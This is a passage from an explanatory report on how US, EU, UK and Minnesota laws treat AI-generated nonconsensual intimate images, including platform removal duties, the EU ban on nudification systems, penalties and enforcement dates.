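| Law | Whom it binds | Duties before anyone shares a picture | Duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms with user-generated content | None to screen requests | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Providers and professional users of AI systems | Prevent the system from making such pictures | Correct reported misuse |
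| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Assess and reduce risks (largest platforms only) | Remove after notice, with no fixed deadline |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content | Assess risks and take proportionate preventive measures | Remove within 48 hours |

(The 48-hour limit for Britain and the lack of a deadline in the EU are from Shultz and colleagues.)

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or AI-generated, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). People who post such images can also face criminal penalties, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains.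 The removal duty covers platforms that provide a forum for users' content. That clearly includes X, but it may not include a generator that returns pictures only to the person who asked for them.

Minnesota has gone further with a law against nudification technology itself. xAI sued to block it in July 2026. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps but argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

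Britain's Online Safety Act treats sharing an AI-generated picture differently from generating one in a private chat. If someone shares the picture on a social network, the Act treats it like any other user's post, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reported that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Act didn't cover that.

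The EU's new ban reaches the generator directly. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited companies from offering an AI system that makes realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies in two cases:

- The system is intended for that purpose.
- Such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

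The regulation's introductory text lists possible safeguards, including cleaner training data, prompt guardrails, output controls and content filters. A provider can choose among them, but the chosen safeguards must together reliably prevent the pictures. A prompt check that ignored uploaded photographs would probably not meet this requirement.

The word "reproducible" recalls the Hangzhou court's point about LoRAs that drew Ultraman every time. In both cases, a system's reliability counts against its provider, but only when the system reliably produces a forbidden picture. The regulation therefore doesn't treat low uncertainty in general as suspicious.

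For edited photographs, the ban applies only if the edit exposes more of the person's intimate parts or changes the sexual activity shown. A service can assess this by comparing the upload with the edited image, but it would still need separate evidence of consent.

The ban is harder to apply to open models. Its second part covers only what a system can do "without requiring significant technical modification", and it is debatable whether adding a ready-made LoRA counts as significant. The ban on use applies to "deployers", a term that excludes purely personal use under the AI Act, so people who make such pictures at home fall mainly under criminal law. Shultz and colleagues had urged the EU to cover the misuse of open models.

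A separate EU rule has required labels on deepfakes since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Labels help protect viewers from deception but do not address the lack of consent from the people depicted.

Violations of the new ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people away from nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. That afternoon, researchers working for Green members of the European Parliament found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still online. The tenth, which came under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The Commission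 is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.
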